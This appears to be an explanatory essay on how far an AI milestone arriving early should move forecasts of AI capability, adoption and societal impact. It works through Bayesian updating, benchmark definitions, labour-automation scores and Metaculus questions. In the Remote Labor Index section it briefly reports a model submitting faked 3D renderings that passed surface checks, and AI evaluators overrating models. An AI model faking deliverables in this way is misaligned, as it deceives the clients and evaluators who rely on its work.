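# How Much an Early AI Milestone Should Change Forecasts of Societal Impact

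## What does it mean for an AI milestone to arrive early?

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, such as pass an exam or run an errand on a computer without supervision. Others concern the effects on people, such as how many will use the systems and whether jobs, wages or economic growth will change. When an AI system does something years before forecasters expected it, whether they should move both kinds of forecast earlier depends on exactly what the system did and on what they already believed about how AI abilities affect people's lives.

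Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that a working general-purpose assistant would exist by the end of 2025, meaning a single AI system that could help with nearly any task a person does at a computer. By the deadline, several companies are selling something that seems to fit that description. The forecaster had also made forecasts about the labour market of 2035. Should those change, and if so, by how much?

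Real forecasters have seen milestones arrive early, sometimes very soon after making their predictions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, was written by a forecaster whose expectations for the whole year were out of date after about two months. By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve, on at least some attempts, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

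### Three claims in one sentence

"AI came early" can mean that a capability came early, that people adopted it quickly, or that society changed. A capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. To say that a capability came early, a forecaster needs a milestone, which consists of a stated capability and a test, fixed in advance, for when it has arrived. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and tasks once it is available. Forecasters measure it by counting users and the hours they spend using the technology. Societal impact is measurable change in outcomes such as employment, productivity, growth or institutions, which no test of an AI system can measure.

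Capability, adoption and societal impact can each arrive without the others. A model might handle a tax accountant's whole caseload in a laboratory while no accounting firm buys it. Hundreds of millions of people might use a chatbot mostly for recipes, with little effect on society. Society can even change before the capability arrives, if employers stop hiring juniors because they expect software to replace them soon. People also disagree about whether impact usually trails capability by a few years or by decades. The forecaster with the 10% estimate so far has evidence only about a capability.

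### How much an unlikely event proves

The standard way to weigh the evidence starts from rival hypotheses. Suppose the forecaster considered two in 2019. The "fast progress" hypothesis gave a working assistant a 30% chance of arriving by 2025, and "slow progress" gave it a 5% chance. The forecaster's prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, was 20% for fast progress and 80% for slow. Weighting the two chances by these priors gives the overall 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

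Odds make the update easy. A prior of 20% against 80% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 30% divided by 5%, or 6. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 4) × 6 = 6 : 4,

which is a posterior, or probability after the evidence, of 60% for fast progress. The forecaster has gone from fairly confident in slow progress to leaning the other way, on one observation.

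The update came from the gap between 30% and 5%, not from the 10% itself. An improbable event is strong evidence only if a rival hypothesis made it much more probable. Every specific hand of thirteen cards at bridge has a chance of about one in 635 billion, but thirteen spades would raise suspicion of cheating where an ordinary hand would not, because a cheat might well deal thirteen spades.

Now put a different pair of hypotheses to the same forecaster: offices absorb a new kind of software within three years, or they take thirty. If the forecaster thought in 2019 that an assistant by 2025 had a 10% chance either way, the likelihood ratio is 1. The assistant's arrival is as surprising as before and it leaves the odds on office habits exactly where they were. (Expectations for 2035 may still shift somewhat, since an earlier start leaves more time for even slow adoption.)

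The calculation also assumes that the assistant really arrived. That assumption is questionable, because a loose test could also explain an early arrival. If any program with a chat window counts, the event might have had a 20% chance under slow progress and a 40% chance under fast progress. The ratio then falls from 6 to 2, and the posterior for fast progress falls from 60% to one in three. The forecaster therefore has to decide what "working" meant before asking how surprised to be or accounting for how early the assistant came, which changes the ratio again.

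### Four tests of a working assistant

People who say that an AI system works usually mean one of four things: someone has shown it doing the task; the public can use it; it does the task reliably, including in cases unlike the ones its developers tested; or it does the task for less than a person would charge. These get harder roughly in that order, although a system can be cheap but unreliable.

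A demonstration is the easiest milestone to pass because the people running it choose the conditions. An assistant that answers questions, explains and drafts had passed both the demonstration and public product milestones by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the original ChatGPT, though below human level in most ways, was "general" in a meaningful sense, unlike any AI system before large language models, the text-trained systems behind such chatbots. On that reading, the forecaster's milestone came three years before the deadline.

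But "assistant" may mean something that does the work rather than advising on it. Companies began selling general-purpose assistants of this kind in 2025 as agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and a rival called Manus was also on sale to the public that year. Defining "assistant" this way moves the milestone from 2022 to 2025.

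### Whether the work is good enough to pay for

The best evidence on reliability for whole jobs is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance work. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, from architecture and animation to data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200; some exceeded 100 hours and $10,000.

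An agent gets the brief and the files and hands in its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority says yes. In October 2025 Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, and ChatGPT agent had 1.3%. The failures were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues describe an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed between renderings. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupt or otherwise unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete.

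In the year a general-purpose agent became a public product, the best one failed to produce acceptable work on 39 of every 40 projects. A forecaster whose test was whether a company sells such an agent would have counted the milestone in the 10% forecast as reached, while one whose test was whether a client would accept the work would not have, and would have had no surprise to explain.

The rate then climbed quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists scores of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the top score thirteen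 months earlier.

Some of the gain came from the set-up around the models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the July agents worked in a loop with a second agent, which played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for repair. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. It also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the run, though it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. The gain is still real, since a buyer would use the loop as well, but the date at which "the model" reached any given threshold depends partly on how much money and scaffolding the testers gave it.

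The date a milestone arrives also depends on who judges it. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones, the AI evaluators overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A forecaster who relied on AI evaluators would have dated the same capability earlier.

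The Remote Labor Index score of 41.3% was less early than the raw jump suggests. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* put about a third of their probability on 40% or more by the end of the year, so a score that high is not very surprising. The market also counts only official figures from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, so a number on Anthropic's launch page does not resolve it.

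### Easy questions, asked twice

The Remote Labor Index measures how many hard jobs a system can finish. It is a weaker guide to whether someone can hand over a job without checking the result, because errors too rare to notice on one try add up when the work repeats. Suppose a hypothetical assistant answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers the same question correctly five times in a row is 0.97^5, or about 86%.

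The assistant therefore seems more reliable to a user who tries it once than to one who depends on it. The first sees an error on perhaps one easy question in thirty. The second, who asks each question five times, sees at least one error on about one question in seven, though the gap narrows if the errors cluster on the same few questions. Similarly, in the February results, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long software tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably.

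Unfamiliar tasks are harder to define, because a task stays unfamiliar only until developers start to prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt to do so, using small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard harness. This software connects the model to the games and lets it carry its own notes forward. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different adapter, and that OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. Both scores are correct, but a milestone worded as "scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have been reached in September only under the set-up that OpenAI featured.

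In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said the key unknown was how robust the ability would prove. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real tasks. Some evidence came in November from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and research work is demanding. Still, the six included the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index, so a weak selection of models is unlikely to explain the result.

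The freelance projects also differ from the work of an ordinary assistant. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, because they could not standardise it. Projects in the index therefore start with written instructions, while a human assistant spends much of the day finding out what the boss wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

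### Cheaper than a person

Cost matters for the later claims more than the other tests do, since a firm has little reason to adopt an assistant that works but costs more than the staff. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the price of the whole bundle of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable price for each project) ÷ (sum of the human prices).

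The measure uses the lower of the human's price and the AI's price for each project, or the human's price if the AI fails. In October 2025 it was close to zero. Manus had completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so the projects it could do were cheaper than average.

Autoflation applies to a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI will get right. Most buyers do not, so they pay for the failures as well. If every attempt by Fable 5 in July had run to its $150 cap, a success rate of 16.1% would mean about $930 of computing for each acceptable deliverable, while the average project in the set cost $633 from a human. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same cap, the figure would be about $360. These are upper bounds on computing costs, because an attempt may cost less than the cap, and they exclude the time spent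 checking the work. Trained evaluators, who had the professional's version for comparison, took 11 minutes on average. Even so, the figures suggest that for a buyer who cannot predict which projects will succeed, AI may have begun to pass the cost test on average between July and November 2026. It probably had not done so for the median project, which cost $200 from a human.

If a general-purpose assistant only has to answer questions and draft text, it arrived in November 2022. If it has to act on a computer and be on sale, it arrived in 2025, just inside the forecaster's deadline. If it has to deliver paid work that a client would accept more often than not, it had still not arrived in November 2026. The choice of test moves the arrival date by more than four years and determines whether the outcome is a large surprise or no surprise, given the forecaster's 10% estimate.

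Public debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same problem. The term has many definitions, most of which involve matching people across a wide range of tasks. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, replied that the evidence did not yet show AI outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is one of OpenAI's own definitions of AGI. Toner notes that serious people had already announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. She attributes this to AI's jagged abilities, which are far above human level in some areas and well below it in others, so definitions that once looked interchangeable are met years apart. Some researchers deny that AGI is a milestone at all.

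### When the wording and the meaning part ways

Fixing a precise test in advance helps with this, but the test can miss what its writers wanted to measure. The longest-running example is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts from the public. The question opened in January 2020, and about 1,800 people have since forecast on it.

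To count, a single unified system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose sentences contain a pronoun that only common sense can resolve;
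- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 this looked like a reasonable description of a machine with broad abilities. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done, with only the Atari game outstanding. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to do all four.

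A model could have every ability the question was meant to capture, and the question would still stay open until someone did the work to show that a system met its detailed conditions. Leading models of 2026 can do SAT mathematics, but the question also requires that the training data hold fewer than ten SAT exams. AI companies do not publish enough detail about their training data for anyone to confirm this, and the data very likely holds more. A judge in a Turing test can expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something dangerous and getting a polite refusal, so a company would have to build a system to impersonate a human, which few have reason to do. For the game, someone has to set up the run and count the hours.

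The wording can also be too easy to satisfy. All four tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be useless for a project that takes a week, which is closer to what most people want from an assistant.

Softer wording also causes a problem, because someone has to interpret it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a forecast that AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after roughly 112,000 steps. Anyone can verify that it finished, but whether a ten-year-old plays better than that is a matter of opinion.

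In September 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was April 2027. By June 2026 it had moved back fourteen months, to June 2028, even though the best models had visibly improved over that period. One plausible reading is that more forecasters were predicting when an AI would meet the question's exact criteria and fewer were predicting when AI would be weakly general in a looser sense, though the medians alone cannot show this. In a listing from the second half of 2026, the question was still unresolved because no AI had met its criteria. The median was then 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

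## How much should one early arrival move a forecast?

So far the forecaster has learned only that a working assistant existed by the end of 2025. People usually learn the arrival date too, and it can change the update a good deal. To use the date, the forecaster needs a probability for every possible arrival year under each hypothesis, rather than only the probability of arrival by the end of 2025.

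### One example in full

The numbers here are made up to illustrate the method. Suppose the assistant's arrival year follows a normal distribution under each hypothesis. If progress is fast, the mean is 2026 and the standard deviation is 2 years, so about two-thirds of the probability falls between 2024 and 2028. If progress is slow, the mean is 2031 and the standard deviation is 4 years, so about two-thirds falls between 2027 and 2035. The prior on fast progress is still 20%. The chance of an assistant by 2025 is then about 31% under fast progress and 7% under slow progress, close to the 30% and 5% used earlier. The average arrival year over both hypotheses is 2030 (0.2 × 2026 + 0.8 × 2031).

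The likelihood ratio for an arrival in year t is the height of the fast curve at t divided by the height of the slow curve:

LR(t) = 2 × exp[(t − 2031)² ÷ 32 − (t − 2026)² ÷ 8].

The factor of 2 appears because the fast curve is half as wide and therefore twice as tall. For 2025 the bracket comes to 36/32 − 1/8 = 1, so the ratio is 2e, or about 5.4. The prior odds of 1 to 4 become 5.4 to 4, which is a posterior of 58% for fast progress. The same steps for other years give:

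| Arrival year | Chance of that year if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.97 | 20% |
| 2022 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.4 | 46% |
| 2025 | 17.6% | 3.2% | 5.4 | 58% |
| 2028 | 12.1% | 7.5% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2032 | 0.22% | 9.7% | 0.02 | 0.6% |

An arrival in 2028 is two years earlier than the forecaster's average expectation, but it raises the probability of fast progress only from 20% to 29%, because 2028 was also a fairly likely year under slow progress. An arrival in 2032, two years later than the average, lowers that probability to nearly zero. The later arrival changes the forecast more because nearly all the probability under fast progress falls within a few years of 2026, while slow progress is compatible with almost any year from 2023 to 2039.

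Even the 58% leaves a 42% chance that progress is slow. A forecaster can do every step correctly and still move the wrong way, as Francetich and Kreps show in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* with a die that may be loaded towards five. Alice starts with a 10% belief that it is loaded. If it is, five comes up 20% of the time, only slightly more often than on a fair die, so four times out of five Alice sees another number and becomes a little less suspicious. Her suspicion does rise on average across the rolls a loaded die might produce, but a single roll is weak evidence. A single AI milestone is usually stronger evidence, but it can still move a forecast the wrong way.

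### When earlier is weaker evidence

According to the table, an assistant arriving in 2025 is good evidence for fast progress, but oddly, one arriving in 2020 is no evidence at all. The ratio peaks at about 5.7 for an arrival early in 2024 and is lower for earlier and later dates. For 2018 it is only 0.13, so a forecaster who followed the arithmetic would conclude from such an early arrival that progress is slow.

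The forecaster should not reason that way. The result arises because a wide bell curve has more probability far from its centre than a narrow one does, so at extreme dates the wide "slow" curve is higher, even though its centre is further away. If both curves had a standard deviation of 3 years, the oddity would disappear. Each year earlier would multiply the ratio by about 1.7, and an arrival in 2020 would favour fast progress by 112 to 1. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio, and TU Berlin's *The Likelihood Ratio Test* lists bell curves that differ only in their means among the families that have it. So whether an earlier arrival should always move the forecast further towards fast progress depends on how uncertain the forecaster was about each date, which people seldom write down.

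For 2020, the probabilities themselves are more useful than their ratio. Under both hypotheses, the chance of arrival that year was about one in 450. When what happened was very unlikely under every hypothesis considered, the most likely explanation is often one that wasn't considered.

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard textbook on probability, made the point with an old telepathy experiment. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the subject guesses 25.36% of cards correctly over many trials, where chance would give 20%. *Miracles and why not to believe them*, an essay that uses such examples, puts the probability of the data under pure chance at 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, almost any prior on telepathy would rise to near certainty. But someone may have cheated, shuffled the cards badly, or recorded the wrong results, and each of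 these was far more probable than telepathy before the experiment.

The same calculation works for the assistant. Suppose the forecaster had reserved 1% for "something I have not thought of", with a 10% chance of an arrival in 2020 if it were true, and had split the other 99% between fast and slow in the old proportions. An arrival in 2020 would raise that 1% to about 31%. What the forecaster should do next depends on the explanation for the early date. If the test was lenient, the arrival is only weak evidence about the pace of research. If researchers found a method nobody had foreseen, the forecaster needs to redraw both curves and redo every later forecast that relied on them.

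### Years in which nothing happens

A forecaster who would update when the assistant arrives must also update when it doesn't. If there is still no assistant in 2028, the probability of fast progress falls from 20% to 5%, because the chance of having no assistant by then was 16% under fast progress and 77% under slow progress, a ratio of about 0.2. The decline would be gradual, to 18% if the assistant was still missing in 2024, 12% in 2026, 5% in 2028 and 1% in 2030, so no single month without it would seem significant.

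Forecasts with a deadline also fall simply because time runs out. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a technical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a formula for events that are equally likely to happen at any moment. If the probability that the event won't happen by the deadline is p when T years remain, and it still hasn't happened when t years remain, that probability becomes p^(t/T). A forecaster who gave the assistant a 10% chance with six years to go started with p = 90%. If there is still no assistant with three years left, the probability of missing the deadline is 0.9^0.5, or about 95%, so the forecast should have dropped to about 5%. With one year left, it should be under 2%.

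A constant risk suits coups and sudden deaths better than technology, where one step usually has to follow another. The essay's example is whether India, with about 160 nuclear warheads, would have 200 by a given date. India has to build the 161st first, so the essay uses a risk that rises over time. In one version, the risk grows with the square of the time elapsed, which would leave the 10% forecast at nearly 9% at the halfway mark and then lower it quickly. An assistant probably also depends on earlier steps, so forecasters have reason to watch for them. If those steps are arriving on schedule, the assistant's absence at the halfway mark is only weak evidence that it will miss the deadline.

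### Why expected updates cancel

These falls offset the rises, so the probability-weighted average of the possible posteriors is exactly the prior. At the start, the forecaster put the chance of an assistant by 2025 at 11.5%. Learning only that it had arrived by then, and not when, would raise the probability of fast progress from 20% to 54%, a gain of about 34 points. Learning that it had not arrived, which had an 88.5% chance, would lower that probability to just under 16%, a loss of about 4 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are each 3.9 points.

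This holds for any evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it follows in one line from the rules of probability:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

A forecaster can count a milestone's early arrival as strong evidence of fast progress only if its absence would have counted as evidence of slower progress. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described the logic of their trials. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, since witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. A forecaster who treats early arrival as proof of fast progress, and late arrival as a sign that laboratories are hiding their best systems, makes the same mistake and no longer learns from arrival dates.

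The amount a forecast would rise if an event happened need not equal the amount it would fall if the event didn't. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through an experiment in which success is either exactly as likely as failure or has some unknown probability, and the analyst starts undecided between the two. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the second possibility a probability of 84% and thinks a sixth success is about 80% likely. A sixth success would raise the 84% to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain but less likely, so the two balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

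Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecast can drift steadily in one direction rather than wander up and down like a share price, because only the average change has to be zero. On a question of the form "will it happen by this date?", tomorrow's forecast will very probably be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher. The assistant forecaster should therefore expect its probability of fast progress to shrink a little in most years. It should not treat this decline as a sign of poor reasoning, or cut the probability to zero now in anticipation.

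But there is a limit on how often a forecast should rise sharply. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that someone who puts a danger at 1% today should give less than a 50% chance to ever being at 2%, and less than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. In general, the chance of ever reaching a higher probability should be at most the present probability divided by the higher one. A forecaster who puts fast progress at 20% should therefore give at most a one-in-four chance to ever reaching 80%. If one in four seems too low, because the forecaster can easily imagine the next few model releases being enough, then the 20% was already too low.

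### From the arrival date to the impact date

All of this concerns the pace of AI research. To predict the labour market of 2035, the forecaster must also assume how the date of societal impact depends on the date the milestone arrives. Two simple models of this relationship lead to opposite conclusions.

In a fixed-lag model,

impact date = arrival date + lag.

Suppose an AI assistant's effects on society come eight years after the assistant itself. If the assistant was expected in 2030 but arrives in 2025, the forecast for its effects moves from 2038 to 2033, which is also five years earlier.

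In a bottleneck model, the assistant also has to wait for what economists call complements, the other things that make a technology useful: reorganised firms, retrained staff, settled rules on liability. Suppose these will be ready in 2042 whatever happens in AI. Then

impact date = the later of (arrival date + 8 years) and 2042.

In this model, the impact comes at the later of two candidate dates. If the assistant arrives in 2030, those dates are 2038 and 2042, so the impact comes in 2042. If it arrives five years earlier, in 2025, the dates are 2033 and 2042, and the impact still comes in 2042. The arrival date matters only after 2034, so a delay can change the forecast even though an earlier arrival does not. For example, delaying the assistant from 2030 to 2036 moves the impact to 2044.

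People have reasons for believing something like each model, and their dispute is separate from how fast AI is improving. A forecaster can make a forecast without settling it. For example, under the fixed-lag model, impact by 2035 requires the assistant to arrive by 2027, which had a 27% chance on the original curves. Under the bottleneck model, impact by 2035 is impossible. A forecaster who gives the models even odds therefore starts at about 13%. Once the assistant arrives in 2025, impact by 2035 becomes certain under the fixed-lag model and remains impossible under the bottleneck model, so the forecast rises to 50%. A forecaster who gives the fixed-lag model only a 20% chance goes from 5% to 20%.

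Both forecasters have roughly quadrupled their estimates, but an even earlier assistant could not raise them further, because each estimate is capped at the weight the forecaster gives the fixed-lag model. If the arrival date was equally likely under both models, it cannot raise that weight, but evidence about the lag itself could.

The forecast now has two peaks, at 2033 and 2042, so it would be a mistake to report it as a single date. At even odds, the average impact date moves from 2040 to 2037.5, half the full five years, but neither model puts the impact in 2037 or 2038. A policy suited to the average could be wrong for both peaks.

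It is uncertain when real bottlenecks will clear, so an early arrival still brings the expected date of impact forward by part of the time gained. If the complements were equally likely to be ready in 2034, 2038, 2042 or 2046, moving the assistant from 2030 to 2025 would bring the impact forward by four years in the first case and not at all in the other three, an average of one year.

An early assistant can also matter because it changes when we expect its successors. Suppose labour-market effects depend on a more capable system, which will arrive in 2030 if progress is fast and 2040 if it is slow. Before the assistant's early arrival, the average forecast date for that system was 2038. The early arrival raises the probability of fast progress to 58%, which moves the average to about 2034. A milestone that came five years early therefore brings the next one forward by a little under four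 years. The same lag models then determine how much this shift moves the forecast of societal impact, and a firm enough bottleneck again leaves that forecast unchanged.

### How far two surprising benchmarks should have moved timelines

Real forecasters rarely have curves like these. In 2022, after two results that nearly everyone had failed to predict, some forecasters argued publicly about what to do without such curves.

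In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of free-response competition problems, and MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in the first round, which closed in June 2022, the results on both were far out in the right tail of the forecasters' distributions. On MATH, the best system scored 50.3%, while forecasters had expected 12.7%.

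Eli Lifland, a forecaster at or near the top of several public leaderboards, had missed both along with the crowd. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland described moving the median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest school competition, from 2047 to 2033. The median for transformative AI, roughly AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, moved from about 2060 to about 2050, and the chance of it by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

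Going from 10% to 20% moves the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The MATH result accounts for at most part of that, since Lifland also cited another researcher's arguments and second thoughts about earlier doubts. So a result that forecasters had thought nearly impossible led to a fairly mild update on the question people cared about most. This can be consistent, because a score that is similarly surprising under every hypothesis does not favour any of them by much.

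A commenter thought the update was too small, arguing that progress had been faster than expected in all the forecasts, so human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected too. Lifland replied that a few data points were not enough to support that conclusion, and cited an earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus, which had found weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

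Neither side had strong evidence. In the review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, 8 of 16 numeric questions had resolved in the direction of faster or less safe AI than predicted. We would expect that from an unbiased crowd, but 16 questions are few, and the tally combines speed with safety. The commenter argued that because benchmark scores rose faster than expected, human-level AI will come sooner than expected. That follows only if people who expect human-level AI sooner also expect benchmark scores to rise faster.

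People who disagree about AI timelines may still expect similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at 421 people who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch points out that a person can hold long timelines and still expect the same scores as everybody else, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for the abilities that matter. A high score would then have a likelihood ratio near 1 for deciding between that person's timeline and a shorter one.

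Lifland admitted having no rule for any of this and adjusted intuitively for "surprisingness". Lifland called the method "very brittle" but added that hardly anyone had a model good enough to do better. Some forecasts on the narrower questions can now be checked. Steinhardt made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, after the shock, and a year later the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those distributions, so that revision was about the right size. Lifland's revision for the Olympiad was too small, since AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, eight years before the revised median.

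### Milestones that come early together

The commenter was counting MATH and MMLU as two surprises. They were partly the same one, since Lifland traced both misses to underestimating the easy improvements that would follow the surge of interest in language models after GPT-3. When milestones share a cause, the forecaster cannot multiply their likelihood ratios as if each were fresh evidence. The correct formula is

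posterior odds = prior odds × (ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given that A has happened).

If the assistant arrived in 2025 and a coding milestone with a ratio of 5.4 taken alone arrived early in the same year, multiplying the two ratios gives a posterior of 88% for fast progress. But an AI that can run a computer can probably write software, so once the assistant exists, the early coding milestone may be 90% likely under fast progress and 60% likely even under slow progress. Its ratio given the assistant is then 1.5, and the posterior is 67%, because the update on the assistant already included most of the coding milestone's evidence.

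This kind of overlap seems common. Epoch observes that scores on tests of computer use and very hard mathematics track scores on coding and research tasks, perhaps because one underlying level of capability drives them all. If a new model beats expectations on five benchmarks at once, the results therefore amount to much less than five independent pieces of evidence. A milestone that depends on other abilities, such as a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen, may be stronger evidence than several of those benchmark results.

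### Counting the milestones that were not early

The forecaster may also have noticed the assistant because it was early. Suppose somebody follows 20 independent milestones, each with a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date. The chance that at least one arrives by then is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and people will write about whichever milestones do.

The remedy is to count the whole list. Let each milestone have a 5% chance under slow progress and a 15% chance under fast. Looked at alone, an early arrival has a ratio of 3 in favour of fast progress. But if exactly one of the 20 came early, the ratio for the full record is about 0.36, which is evidence for slow progress, because under fast progress there should have been about three. Two early arrivals are close to neutral, at 1.2, and three give a ratio of about 4. (Correlation complicates this too. If the milestones share a cause, early arrivals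 will bunch, and both an empty list and a crowded one become more likely.)

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research group AI Impacts, applies similar reasoning to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, the related game shogi, and Go. Some people saw AlphaZero as a sudden jump in ability and expected more jumps to follow. AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, replied that if this was the only jump across many areas, it raises the expectation of others only slightly and gives no reason to expect one in any particular area. The group had verified only about five cases, across all technologies, of a single advance worth more than about ten years of previous progress. It added that a confirmed jump on a measure people had already been working to improve would count for more.

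Selection also distorts tallies of past forecasts. A question about when something will happen can resolve within its first two years only if the thing happens in that time, so an early count of resolved questions will overrepresent fast arrivals even if the forecasters were unbiased. The review of Metaculus questions excluded date questions to avoid possible selection effects. Steinhardt's contest offers a cleaner comparison because it fixed both the benchmarks and the dates beforehand. Progress far exceeded the forecasts on two of its four benchmarks, and those are the two that became famous. Progress on one of the others, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures, was slower than the forecasters expected.

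### Dates that depend on the test

The worked example assumed that the forecaster knew when the assistant arrived. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article that grades a list of forecast milestones, describes working out when AI first achieved something as hard and subjective. Small details of a test can change the answer a lot. Steinhardt's contest put the best MATH score in June 2023 at 69.6%. The same research had produced a result about ten points higher, but it did not count because the system had trained on data that the rules excluded. Soon after the closing date, another system scored 84.3% using a code interpreter, and a reader asked whether that counted. One of the people behind the benchmark objected that the questions assume no calculator. He or she argued that a short program can solve many of them by trying a thousand candidate answers and keeping the one that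 works, which tests a different skill.

Under the loosest test, the general-purpose assistant arrived in 2022, and the curves in the example give fast progress a posterior probability of 46%. If the test is an agent on sale, it arrived in 2025 and the probability is 58%. If the assistant must deliver acceptable paid work, it has not yet arrived, and the probability falls to about 8%. Depending on the test, a forecaster with the same prior and the same facts could report that the evidence strongly favours either fast or slow progress.

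At most one of those figures can be right, because the curves were meant for one test. If a forecaster chose 2026 and 2031 with paid work in mind but takes the arrival date from a product launch, almost any technology will look early, because a launch is an easier test to pass than paid work.

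## Does society change soon after a capability appears?

A forecaster who gives the fixed-lag and bottleneck models even odds is guessing about how societies absorb technology. Economists, historians and AI researchers have evidence on this, but some draw opposite conclusions from it.

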